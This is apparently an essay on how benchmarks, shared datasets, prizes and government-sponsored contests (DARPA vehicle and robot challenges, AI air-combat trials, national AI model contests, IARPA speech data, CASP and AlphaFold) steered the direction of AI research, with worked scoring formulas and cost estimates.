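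After 2013 researchers also converged on particular models. Gururaja and colleagues found that 46.7% of the 2021 papers in the main archive of language research cited BERT, a language model from Google. Only two other papers had ever been cited by more than a fifth of a year's papers. A citation does not prove that a researcher used the model. Benchmarks were also not the only cause of the convergence. Interviewees pointed to free software libraries too, which made popular methods easy to run but left anyone with an unusual idea to write everything from scratch.

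*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's paper, describes a loop between benchmarks and neural networks. Large networks raised the scores, but nobody could easily explain how they worked, so reviewers found it harder to judge them by anything except their scores.

### A few datasets from a few institutions

If a metric influences which methods researchers choose, the owner of a popular dataset has influence too. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how few datasets researchers rely on, using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers. For each of 133 tasks, they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes. If a task has n datasets, and papers use dataset i a total of xᵢ times, with an average of x̄ uses per dataset, then

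G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

They multiplied the Gini coefficient, G, by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. The corrected figure is zero when papers use all the datasets equally and one when every paper uses the same dataset. For example, if a task has four datasets and papers use them 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, G is 360/800, or 0.45, and the corrected figure is 0.60.

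That was the median for 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, the researchers estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was smaller in language research, where groups more often built their own datasets.

Researchers also often used datasets made for other tasks. In half of the research communities, at least 57.8% of papers did so. In computer vision, the figure was 71.9%. Only about 7% of papers on generating images tested their systems on data designed for that purpose. Through this spillover, a sponsor's choices about what to photograph and how to label it can affect research the sponsor never considered. Borrowing a dataset takes less work than making one and is often sensible, but the data may fit the new task badly.

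Koch and colleagues traced 43,140 uses of datasets and found that more than half involved datasets introduced by only twelve institutions. They credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it, so the figure shows who built the datasets, not who funded them. They also examined funding for face recognition, where four of the eight leading datasets had been funded entirely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. These four accounted for about a third of all uses. One of them, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, was later withdrawn amid a controversy over privacy.

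The catalogue favours recent papers, and volunteers supplied many of its labels. Some concentration is also justified, because researchers can compare results only if they use the same data. The harm depends on the flaws in the most popular datasets. Several of the leading face datasets contained serious racial and gender biases, which a new system could reproduce while setting a record score.

### Objections and replies

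An old complaint about benchmarks is that a high score may not mean much outside the test. The Netflix Prize, for example, offered $1 million in 2006 to anyone who could predict Netflix customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than the company's own system. The winners did so in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms. But *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) recounts that Netflix never used the winning system, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then the company had also started streaming films and could see what people watched, so predicting ratings mattered less.

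ImageNet's main metric had flaws. It counted an answer as correct if the official label was among a system's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a system shown a miniature schnauzer could guess "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" and get full marks. By one estimate, about a fifth of the images had more than one plausible label.

A second worry is that years of repeated use may overfit systems to one particular set of test images. Researchers have checked this by collecting new test images in the same way as the old ones. On a recreated ImageNet test, systems did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. MNIST's creators had made 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the other 50,000 and found that error rates shifted slightly while the order of the systems largely held.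 They attribute the stable order to comparing systems on the same digits, since all of them are likely to have difficulty with a badly written seven.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt uses such results to defend benchmarks. He accepts nearly all the criticisms, including that benchmarks narrow research and favour large companies, but argues that rankings carry over to other datasets even when scores do not. Researchers built a dataset of noisy web images, called ImageNot, to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

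Hardt's strong evidence on overfitting suggests that neural networks won because they really were more accurate, not because they had learned the quirks of one dataset. But these rankings measure only accuracy, so we cannot tell from them whether the field gave up too much in explanation or efficiency. Hardt also thinks the defence is weaker for language models. Companies train them on much of the internet, so the training data may include material close to the test. Many benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top.

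The most serious objection to benchmarks' influence on the direction of research is that they discourage exploration. A new idea usually scores worse than a mature one, so a researcher who needs a publication does better to adjust the leading method. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, argues that this incentive also favours groups with large computing budgets, and that a simple experiment isolating why something works may never get published. Protein research shows how understanding can lag behind prediction. Systems now predict protein shapes very well, but Koch and Peterson write that biologists are no closer to understanding how proteins fold.

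Kenneth Church and Mark Liberman, who both defend DARPA's method, answer critics mainly by pointing out that the freedom those critics miss had already ended with the funding collapse, before the tests began. Liberman told Koch and Peterson that one colleague compared the new tests to "being in first grade again", but money was scarce and researchers took part. This is a good argument for starting the tests in the 1980s, but a much weaker one for keeping a single score after the money had returned.

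### Would cheaper computing have done the same?

Neural networks might have taken over without any shared tests, because computers became much faster over the same decades. The timing partly supports this view. Researchers had ranked systems by accuracy for about 25 years before 2012, and in that time several families of methods flourished, but neural networks were not the favourites. Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed blamed evaluation for the decline of neural networks, because funders would not support ideas that did not score well immediately. Accuracy tests therefore held neural networks back while computing was expensive and promoted them once it was cheap.

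Shared tests did not depend on the state either. Highleyman, whose handwriting dataset other laboratories used in the 1960s, worked at Bell Labs. Orr and Kang write that one method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% reached only 19.6% on that data. Companies would also have had their own reasons to pursue accuracy. Google and Facebook sold advertising that depended on good predictions, and with their enormous amounts of data they could have discovered the value of large networks privately.

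Cheap computing does not explain why researchers cared so much about accuracy. If conferences in 2012 had still expected learning curves and an explanation of how a method worked, AlexNet would have impressed people without making other research so hard to publish. Without the public ranking, supporters of other methods could also have argued for years that the comparison with AlexNet was unfair, as researchers had argued about earlier comparisons in the 1960s and 1970s.

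Koch and Peterson cannot separate these causes, and they do not claim that benchmarks acted alone. It would be useful to test whether neural networks spread sooner in subjects with well-established benchmarks, but their counts combine all 14 conferences. On the present evidence, cheaper computing and larger datasets would probably have made neural networks the leading method for images and speech even without shared tests. Shared tests probably made the change happen sooner and left fewer alternatives in use. DARPA's share of that effect is harder to estimate, because by 2012 universities and companies were running most of the tests themselves. DARPA also could not have planned the result, since in the 1990s the same emphasis on accuracy was helping the rivals of neural networks.

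## Prizes and contests for vehicles, robots and national AI models

In the 2000s DARPA offered inducement prizes to encourage work on vehicles that could drive themselves across a desert. Research groups had to build a vehicle before they could show that it worked, whereas they could enter DARPA's speech tests without buying much equipment because the agency supplied the recordings.

### Who pays for failure

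DARPA pays a prize only if an entrant succeeds, so entrants bear the cost of failure. But the agency needs a goal that it can define in advance and check without dispute, such as finishing a route within ten hours. Congress allowed DARPA to award up to $10 million a year in prizes, though a senior Pentagon official had to approve any contest paying more than $1 million.

A prize also attracts publicity, which can bring in people whom a call for proposals would never reach. DARPA expected perhaps half a dozen teams for its first desert race in 2004 and received 106 applications. It received 195 for the second race in 2005, 160 of them from new teams. A team funded by a Louisiana insurance company finished fourth that year. DARPA (2006) cited this wider reach in a report to Congress as one of its reasons for using a prize.

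Most entrants could expect to lose money. The 2005 race had a single prize of $2 million, and The Register (2006) reported that the most successful teams had built vehicles costing well over $1 million. If a team expected to spend $1 million and put its chance of winning at one in four, its expected prize would be 0.25 × $2 million, or $500,000, so it would lose $500,000 on average. To break even it would need a 50% chance of winning, and at most two teams in a race can have a chance that good.

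A team might still enter sensibly if

pV + B > C

where p is its chance of winning, V is the prize, C is its cost and B is the value of everything else it gains by taking part. In this example B must be worth more than $500,000. For a university, B might include research papers, good students and donations. Stanford's supporters in 2005 included Volkswagen, Intel, a venture capital firm and Red Bull. Oshkosh, which makes military trucks, had a product to advertise, and within four months of the race it had demonstrated some of its technology on an Army supply vehicle. Some teams probably also overestimated p.

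The sponsor can therefore get much more work than it pays for. If the 43 semi-finalists of 2005 had spent an average of $300,000 each (an invented figure), they would have spent $12.9 million competing for a $2 million prize. That is a bargain for DARPA but not necessarily for society, because many teams spent money solving the same problems separately. DARPA also spent about $7.8 million staging the 2005 race, nearly four times the prize.

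### The desert and urban races

Fifteen vehicles set off across the Mojave Desert on March 13, 2004. One crashed into a fence, and another reversed when it reached sagebrush. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went the farthest, covering about seven miles of the 142-mile route before it took a hairpin turn too fast. Nobody won the $1 million prize. The next day, DARPA announced that it would hold another race (DARPA, 2014).

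| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles, desert | 132 miles, desert | About 60 miles, streets with traffic |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5, of which 4 in time | 6 |
| Winner | None | Stanley (Stanford), 6 h 53 min | Boss (Carnegie Mellon and partners), just over 4 h |
| Prizes | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |

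*The three DARPA vehicle races.*

For the 2005 race, DARPA staff judged videos from 136 teams, visited 118 of them and put 43 through eight days of trials at a California speedway. They barred teams from the area around the desert route ten weeks before the race and revealed the exact route only two hours before the start. The route worked like a held-out test set, because no team could tune its vehicle to the route's bends and tunnels.

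Stanley, Stanford's entry, finished about 11 minutes faster than the next vehicle. All but one of the 23 starters went further than the best vehicle of 2004. The courses differed, so the distances are only a rough measure of progress, but an increase from seven miles to 132 in 19 months is too large to be due mainly to terrain. The vehicles had changed less than their software. DARPA's report calls the race "in large measure a software race", since every vehicle that started was mechanically capable of finishing. Stanley was an ordinary Volkswagen whose throttle and brakes already worked electronically. Its builders added laser range finders, a camera and radar, and wrote software that combined their readings into a map of where it was safe to drive.

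The Urban Challenge, held on November 3, 2007, at a former air force base in California, added moving obstacles, which the 2005 rules had not included. DARPA put 30 cars with professional drivers on the course and judged the robots on their time and on how well they followed California's driving rules. Each team received a map two days ahead but learned only five minutes before its start which points its vehicle had to visit. In the final, the MIT and Cornell vehicles collided at low speed, and officials stopped Oshkosh's large truck moments before it would have hit a building.

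The third race, in 2007, was no longer a pure inducement prize, because DARPA offered selected teams up to $1 million each for development in return for limited rights to use the technology. In the first two races, teams could not charge their expenses to a government contract. DARPA's spending records show that 11 teams received about $10 million between them, roughly three times the prize money. Nine received the full $1 million or less than $1,000 short of it. The grants shifted part of the risk of failure back to the government, but they let teams take part without a rich sponsor.

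For part of 2006, DARPA offered no prize money. *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*, a notice from Princeton's team, PAVE, reported that Congress had not renewed DARPA's power to award prizes and that winners would get trophies instead. The team planned to enter anyway. By December the Pentagon had approved cash prizes again. Fewer teams applied than in 2005, but the task was also much harder, so the drop is weak evidence of how much the money mattered.

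DARPA has published two versions of the finish. According to its archived account, Stanford's Junior crossed the line first, at 1:43 pm, and Boss followed a minute later. According to its current page, Boss arrived at 1:43 and Junior 19 minutes later. The vehicles had started one at a time, so Junior could have crossed first and still taken longer. The 19 minutes are probably the difference between their running times. Both versions are consistent with Boss's official win.

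### From the races to Waymo

Boss's design shows what the races had taught researchers by 2007. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) describes four main parts of its software. The perception software combined readings from 17 sensors into a model of the road, fixed objects and other vehicles. A mission planner found the fastest route to the next checkpoint. Another program applied the rules of the road, for example by working out whose turn it was at a junction. A motion planner generated many possible paths for the next few seconds, discarded those that would lead to a collision, and chose the best remaining one.

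Boss's main sensor was a spinning unit with 64 lasers, made by Velodyne. Velodyne's founders had entered the 2005 race as Team DAD and built an early version of the sensor for it. Their vehicle stopped after 26 miles and came 12th, but the sensor may have been the most useful hardware to come out of the race. The prize rewarded only the fastest vehicle, not hardware that helped other teams, so Team DAD could profit from its invention only by selling it.

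Google also recruited from the challenge teams when it started its self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team. New Equipment Digest reports that Thrun's first hires were all veterans of the Urban Challenge, including Chris Urmson, the technical leader of the Boss team. By late 2010, eight of the roughly 15 people on Google's team had ties to Carnegie Mellon, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010). Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020) recounts that Google's founders challenged the engineers to drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without a human taking over.

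The official histories may give the race winners too much credit. IEEE Spectrum's *The Unknown Start-up That Built Google's First Self-Driving Car* found that 510 Systems, a tiny company in Berkeley, had largely built Google's first car. Google quietly bought the company in 2011 and left it out of its account of the project. But 510 Systems co-founder Anthony Levandowski had entered a self-driving motorcycle in the desert races, so this account also links the car to DARPA.

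The prizes probably brought driverless taxis forward by some years, but a single case cannot show how many, and econometric studies of other prizes give only a rough guide. Research on self-driving cars was much older than the races. In 1995 a German group led by Ernst Dickmanns had driven a car from Munich to Denmark with little human help. The races also left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, and solving those problems took Google and its successor many years and billions of dollars. But carmakers cut their research after the 2008 financial crisis, and General Motors, the main sponsor of Boss, filed for bankruptcy in 2009. Google could start quickly because the races had already trained a team and shown that the task was feasible.

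Google's project became Waymo, which had opened its driverless taxis to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It gives more than half a million rides a week. In California, it gave about 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). From July to September, its cars there drove nearly 48% of their miles without a passenger. They also stopped for help from remote staff about five times per 1,000 miles, which DARPA's rules would not have allowed.

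Waymo's safety record is good overall. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Unusual situations remain a weakness. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company then paused freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

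DARPA originally held the races to help meet a goal set by Congress that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The military fell far short of that goal. The prizes advanced autonomous driving, as DARPA wanted, but the main buyer was a technology company with a different use for it.

### Robots that few customers wanted

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, DARPA tried to repeat the success with disaster-response robots that could work in buildings designed for people. The Robotics Challenge ran from 2012 to 2015. In the final, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, which included driving a small vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Human operators guided the robots over a radio link that DARPA deliberately made unreliable. A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, won $2 million by finishing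 all eight tasks in about 44 minutes, while many of the other robots fell over.

In the Subterranean Challenge, which ran from 2018 to 2021, teams of robots had to explore tunnels, underground stations and caves, where satellite positioning does not work and radio signals fade. They had to find objects such as backpacks and phones and report their locations. In the final, held in a Kentucky cavern, the top two teams each found 23 of the 40 objects. CERBERUS, an international group of universities and companies that used walking and flying robots, won $2 million on a tie-break.

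The robotics contests cost much more than the vehicle races. According to DARPA's records, the Robotics Challenge had a budget of $91.6 million and the Subterranean Challenge $82.3 million, compared with $25.2 million for the Urban Challenge. The Robotics Challenge paid out $3.5 million in prizes, less than 4% of its budget. Most of the rest paid for things that entrants could not easily have provided themselves. In one early contract, DARPA paid $7 million to Boston Dynamics, which built the Atlas robots that several teams used. Teams in the desert races could start with a car from a dealer, but there was no equivalent for a robot with arms and legs. Teams in the Robotics Challenge therefore had to deal with unreliable hardware as well as software.

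A shortage of customers probably slowed these robots even more. Billions of people already pay for car journeys, so a company that removes the driver has an obvious business. Fire services and mine rescuers are few, have small budgets and need such a robot only occasionally. Google's experience suggests that money and talent were not enough. It built a taxi service with engineers from the Urban Challenge but found no comparable use for the winners of the robot trials. In 2013 it bought Boston Dynamics and Schaft, a Japanese company whose robot came first in that year's trials. It withdrew Schaft from the final, agreed in 2017 to sell Boston Dynamics, and later closed Schaft.

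Time may explain some of the difference. Thirteen years passed between the Urban Challenge and Waymo's first driverless service for the general public, and the Subterranean Challenge ended only in 2021. Its methods for mapping without satellites are also useful in ordinary work, such as inspecting mines and industrial plants.

The military itself is a buyer for the robots in DARPA's next contest. DARPA's *Surgical* describes a competition for robots that could assist trauma surgeons, and eventually operate alone, when a battle or disaster injures more people than the available surgeons can treat. Teams will compete for $3.5 million in March 2027. They must show that their robots can work beside a surgeon, perform some tasks independently and learn new ones from a few examples. The last requirement rewards a general ability that would be valuable well outside surgery.

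### Contests for air combat

In August 2020, eight teams entered AI pilots in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament of simulated close-range fights between F-16 jets. Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, won with a program it had trained on an enormous number of simulated fights. The program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their fights.

The simulation favoured the program by giving it the other aircraft's exact position, which a real pilot has to work out from instruments and eyesight. It also rewarded head-on gun attacks, which air forces forbid in training because the aircraft might collide. The trials therefore showed that software could master this simulation, but were weaker evidence of how it would perform in real combat.

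DARPA then moved the work into real aircraft. In its Air Combat Evolution program, AI pilots flew a modified F-16 called the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed jet. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI pilot was also flying one of a group of standard F-16s converted for such tests. A human pilot stays in the cockpit and can take control with a switch. The aircraft will serve a newer program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, on long-range combat between several aircraft. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes close-range mock dogfights as routine for AI by September 2026 and long-range combat as the next step.

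The Air Force is already buying aircraft that could use this software. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside human pilots. In June 2026 it awarded Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build the first ones, while six other companies compete to develop their software (Novelly, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, 2026). In November several of the jets flew in formation and practised long-range tactics using software from Shield AI (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026). Shield AI had bought Heron Systems in 2021. A General Atomics jet also fired an air-to-air missile in a test over the Mojave Desert, following a similar test of Anduril's aircraft in July (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*,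 2026).

AI for air combat went from a simulated contest to weapons tests in about six years, much faster than disaster robots advanced. The government that sponsored the contest was also the customer, so it could set the task, pay for the test aircraft and then order the product. The Air Force was already developing uncrewed wingmen before 2020, so the trials were not the sole cause of this progress. They probably sped up the software, and pilots' acceptance of it, more than the aircraft. This is the clearest case of a state steering AI towards military autonomy, since no private market would have paid for an AI that wins dogfights.

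### Orders, computing and data as rewards

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program rewards winners with purchase orders instead of prizes. It holds contests called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly competing companies' small attack drones. The first, in early 2026, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that 19 companies entered 23 designs in the second Gauntlet and that operators made 1,858 flights. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the nine companies on the two leaderboards.

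Purchase orders give companies different reasons to enter than a cash prize does. The winner of the 2005 race received a single $2 million payment and then had to find customers, while a Gauntlet winner gains customers, revenue and a reason to build a factory. Two more main rounds are due, so a company that loses can improve its drone and try again, and less of its spending is wasted.

Performance improved between the rounds. Only 24% of drones flew 10 km in the first Gauntlet, while all 11 designs tested at long distance in the second reached 15 km. The comparison overstates the gain, because the second round had a separate long-range category and companies presumably entered suitable designs in it. The Gauntlets are only partly an AI contest, because they reward range, price and success in the operators' hands. A company will add autonomy only if it helps with those.

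Governments that want national AI models have also offered computing time as a prize. A group training a large language model needs computing power before it can show any results, so a cash prize at the end would come too late for most entrants. In 2024, the European Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge divided €1 million and, more importantly, eight million hours on public supercomputers among four companies. A larger contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, followed in 2026 and required a model with at least 400 billion parameters that would work in all the EU's official languages. The language rule steers developers towards languages that American companies might neglect. The size rule is harder to defend, because a smaller model that performed equally well would be cheaper to run.

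In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose groups led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage for its national AI model contest. It offered the five groups computing power, data and help with hiring, and planned to review them about every six months and drop the weakest. In the first review, benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' judgements for 35 and users' for 25.

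The ministry also required each group to build its model independently. In January 2026 it eliminated two groups instead of the planned one. NC AI had scored too low. Naver Cloud had scored well enough to continue, but it broke the independence rule by using a pretrained image-processing component from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reusing published components is normal in AI research and often saves money, so a contest scored only on performance would have encouraged it. South Korea made independence a requirement because it was willing to give up some performance to reduce its dependence on foreign companies.

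## Public data for problems that companies neglect

The contests for national AI models supported work that large companies were already doing elsewhere. Public money should make more difference where no company would have paid for the work.

Suppose a dataset costs C to make and is worth S in total to everyone who uses it, and a company could capture a share s of that value through sales. The company will pay for the data if sS is greater than C. Public money is both necessary and worth spending when

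sS < C < S

For example, recording a little-studied language might cost $3 million and bring benefits worth $20 million. If most speakers are poor and competitors can copy the data, a company might capture only 5% of the benefits, or $1 million, so it would not make the recordings. If it could capture 40%, or $8 million, it would probably make them without a grant, so a grant would mainly save it money.

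Mitchell, Sun and colleagues (2021) argued in *A National AI for Good Initiative* that a lack of good public data often holds back AI for major social and scientific problems, and they urged the US government to address this gap. Sharing strengthens the case for government action, because a second user adds almost nothing to the cost of a dataset. Cieri, Fiumara and colleagues (2020) write in *A Progress Report on Activities at the Linguistic Data Consortium* that an institution can join the consortium for less than the price of a high-end laptop and get many datasets that each cost ten to a thousand times as much to create.

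Companies may ignore a problem because few people want it solved, as DARPA found with disaster robots. They may also neglect a problem only temporarily, in which case public money just makes the data available sooner.

### Languages with few recordings

IARPA's Babel program, which ran from 2012 to 2016, paid for speech data in languages that few American intelligence analysts understood. The analysts needed to search thousands of hours of recordings for particular words, but building a speech system for a new language took months or years. In *Babel Program*, a presentation to the teams, program manager Mary Harper noted that about 330 languages had more than a million speakers but that researchers had studied only a few. She wrote in her notes that the program's purpose was "to shape the speech recognition research" to suit the intelligence agencies.

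Contractors collected the speech for each language in countries where people spoke it. About 2,000 people per language agreed to talk by phone to an automated system and then to a friend, from places such as offices, streets and moving cars. Rubino counts 26 languages, including Cantonese, Pashto, Zulu and Guarani, in *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages*. Gales, Knill and Ragni (2017) count 25 in *Low-Resource Speech Recognition and Keyword-Spotting*. The full pack for each language contained 40 to 80 hours of transcribed speech.

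In each period the teams practised on several languages and were then tested on a "surprise" language, which IARPA revealed only when the timed test began. IARPA also barred the teams from hiring experts in the languages, so they had to find methods that would transfer to new ones. The first surprise language was Vietnamese, in March 2013. According to Fiscus and Chen, NIST opened that test to outside groups, which had four weeks to build a system and one week to search the recordings.

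| Period | Practice languages planned | Time to build for the surprise language | Transcribed speech in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 4 weeks | 40–80 hours |
| Option 1 | 5 | 3 weeks | 10 hours |
| Option 2 | 6 | 2 weeks | 3 hours |
| Option 3 | 7 | 1 week | 40–80 hours |

*Babel's four periods. The first three columns come from Harper's plan and the last from Gales and colleagues.*

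NIST scored the searches with the term-weighted value. For each keyword,

value = 1 − (P_miss + 999.9 × P_fa)

where P_miss is the share of the keyword's occurrences that the system missed. P_fa is the number of false alarms divided by the number of chances to raise one, which NIST set at roughly one per second of speech. Suppose people say a keyword ten times in ten hours of recordings, and a system finds six of these and raises three false alarms. P_miss is 0.4 and P_fa is 3/35,990, so the value is about 0.52. The final score averages the values of all keywords equally, however rare they are. If a keyword occurs only once, missing it costs the full point, which suits an analyst looking for an unusual name.

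IARPA kept the minimum score at 0.3 while it cut the time allowed. A system could reach that score with a poor transcript because it searched many alternative guesses at each word. On Javanese, one Cambridge University system scored 0.36 although it got about 60% of the words wrong. Later Cambridge systems, which combined several models, reached 0.50 with about 51% of words wrong. On Georgian, the last surprise language, the earlier type of system scored 0.60, but on Igbo it scored only 0.29. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the best possible cut-off for each system. Rubino, a program manager at IARPA, concludes that the teams proved they could build an effective search system in one week. Gales and colleagues, who took part, still called the problem "highly challenging" and thought systems made limited use of what languages have in common.

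Free web text could not replace the recordings. The Cambridge team had about 535,000 words of transcribed Pashto and collected another 105 million words from the web. For keywords missing from the original transcripts, the extra text raised the score from 0.24 to 0.41, but the share of words the system got wrong fell only from 44.1% to 43.8%.

### From keywords to English questions

MATERIAL, which IARPA launched in 2017, let an analyst type a query in English and get back foreign documents and recordings with short English summaries. IARPA's *MATERIAL* (2022) lists nine languages: Tagalog, Swahili, Somali, Lithuanian, Bulgarian, Pashto, Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian. *Corpora for Cross-Language Information Retrieval in Six Less-Resourced Languages* (Zavorin, Bills and colleagues, 2020) describes the data for the first six. For each language, teams received about 800,000 words with English translations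 and between 77 and 180 hours of telephone speech. The organisers collected about 15,000 more documents per language and kept most for the final test. The training text came only from news, but the test also included blogs and broadcasts, so teams had to handle material unlike their training data.

The score had the same form as Babel's, with a weight of 40 on false alarms. Suppose ten of 13,500 documents are relevant, and a system returns eight of them along with 30 irrelevant ones. Its score is 1 − (0.2 + 40 × 30/13,490), or about 0.71. Missing one relevant document lowers the score about as much as 34 false alarms, so the rule favours a system that gives the analyst too much to read over one that misses relevant documents.

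In *Beyond Ranked Lists*, Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025) report last-phase results for their own team at the University of Southern California and two others. The best scores on Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian ranged from 0.825 to 0.850 for text and 0.719 to 0.795 for speech. IARPA also ran an open contest in Swahili with small cash prizes, which 37 teams entered, according to Slator's *Found in Swahili*.

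At first, Babel's recordings probably added a lot to what companies would have collected on their own, because companies had little reason to record private phone calls in Dholuo or Tok Pisin. MATERIAL's written text probably added less, since Google's public translator already covered all nine languages when the program began.

Companies later found Babel's data useful. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning for Speech Recognition* (2020), from Facebook, used it to train and test a speech model for 53 languages. IARPA had not released the official evaluation recordings, so the researchers tested the model on the development set. A larger successor, *XLS-R* (2021), used about 1,000 hours of Babel speech in 17 languages, less than 0.3% of its mostly European training data. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), from the same company, by then called Meta, again used 17 Babel packs for a model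 that covers more than 1,600 languages.

By then there were many other sources of speech data. *BuzzASR* (2026) calls Babel an early effort and lists later collections, including FLEURS, with 102 languages, and Project Vaani, with more than 30,000 hours of speech from the Indian subcontinent, both supported by Google. Babel therefore seems to have made speech data for its languages available several years earlier than it would otherwise have been. Its recordings of spontaneous phone calls are still harder to replace than recordings of people reading sentences aloud.

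### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. The Protein Data Bank, which began in 1971 with seven structures, collects the results and publishes them for free. Governments and charities pay for most of the experiments, and the main journals require authors to deposit their structures.

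The bank held roughly 170,000 structures in 2020. Stephen Burley and colleagues at its American branch have estimated that repeating the experiment behind an average structure would cost about $100,000. Replacing the whole collection would therefore have cost about

170,000 × $100,000 = $17 billion

Biologists mostly solved the protein structures to answer their own questions, so governments did not spend $17 billion on data for AI. Storing and sharing the structures added far less to the cost. But no AI company would have spent $17 billion on training data for a method that might not work. Drug companies also solve structures, but they keep many of them private. CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, first obtained large datasets from drug companies in 2024, when Roche and Idorsia supplied 228 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached.

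CASP has taken place every two years since 1994. Its organisers ask laboratories for unpublished protein structures that they have just solved or are about to solve, and send competitors only the amino acid sequences. The laboratories keep their results confidential until the predictions are in, and independent assessors then compare the two. In 2024, 110 research groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*).

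The best-known score is the global distance test, or GDT. University of Virginia Research Computing's *CASP Competitions* explains that it measures how many of the protein's alpha carbons (one central atom in each amino acid) lie close to their true positions. A program lays the predicted shape over the real one and finds the percentage of these atoms that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, where an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. The score is the average of the four percentages:

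GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If the percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 95, the score is about 81. The wide thresholds give credit for a roughly correct fold, so early methods could show progress long before they were accurate enough to be useful.

Google's AI company DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. Its system, AlphaFold, used a neural network to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids, then searched for a shape that matched them. On the hardest category of proteins, which resembled no known structure, its median score was about 60, well ahead of earlier winners. In 2020 a redesigned system, AlphaFold 2, predicted atom positions directly. Its median score was about 87 on the hardest category and 92 overall. CASP's organisers consider many of the 2020 predictions comparable in accuracy to experiments.

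DeepMind supplied the method, computing power and engineers for AlphaFold, but it could not have built the system without training on the Protein Data Bank and public collections of protein sequences. RNA, a related molecule, offers a rough comparison. When CASP tested predictions of RNA structure in 2024, deep learning did no better than older methods, and nearly all predictions were poor unless a similar structure was already known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably that the bank holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, although RNA structures may also be harder to predict.

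How much difference CASP itself made is less certain. DeepMind could have trained AlphaFold without it, but would have found it harder to convince biologists that the system worked on unseen proteins. The contest also gave computer scientists a clear problem to work on. Researchers at the Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory, copied the format in June 2025 for a contest on simulating cells. One of them told The Scientist that CASP had formalised the prediction task (*How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*).

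CASP was cheap to run. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024) records a grant of $638,990 for the year. At that rate, 30 years of CASP would cost about $19 million, or roughly 0.1% of the estimated cost of replacing the data. Yet the grant's project period ended in May 2025, and *Science* magazine reported that year that the contest was close to shutting down for lack of money. The contest survived, and according to CASP (2026), competitors submitted predictions for the 17th round until September 2026. Its website still lists the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences as sponsor, though the listing does not show how much the institute now pays.

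The organisers have since moved the contest towards problems that AlphaFold did not solve. For 2026 they asked for RNA, drug-like molecules bound to proteins, and antibodies attached to their targets. Their rule of thumb was to avoid structures that AlphaFold 3, a later version, could already predict well. This keeps researchers working on unsolved problems, but it makes average scores from different years impossible to compare. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and China's national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places, including one for antibody complexes. A small grant from an American agency can thus steer publicly funded work in China too.

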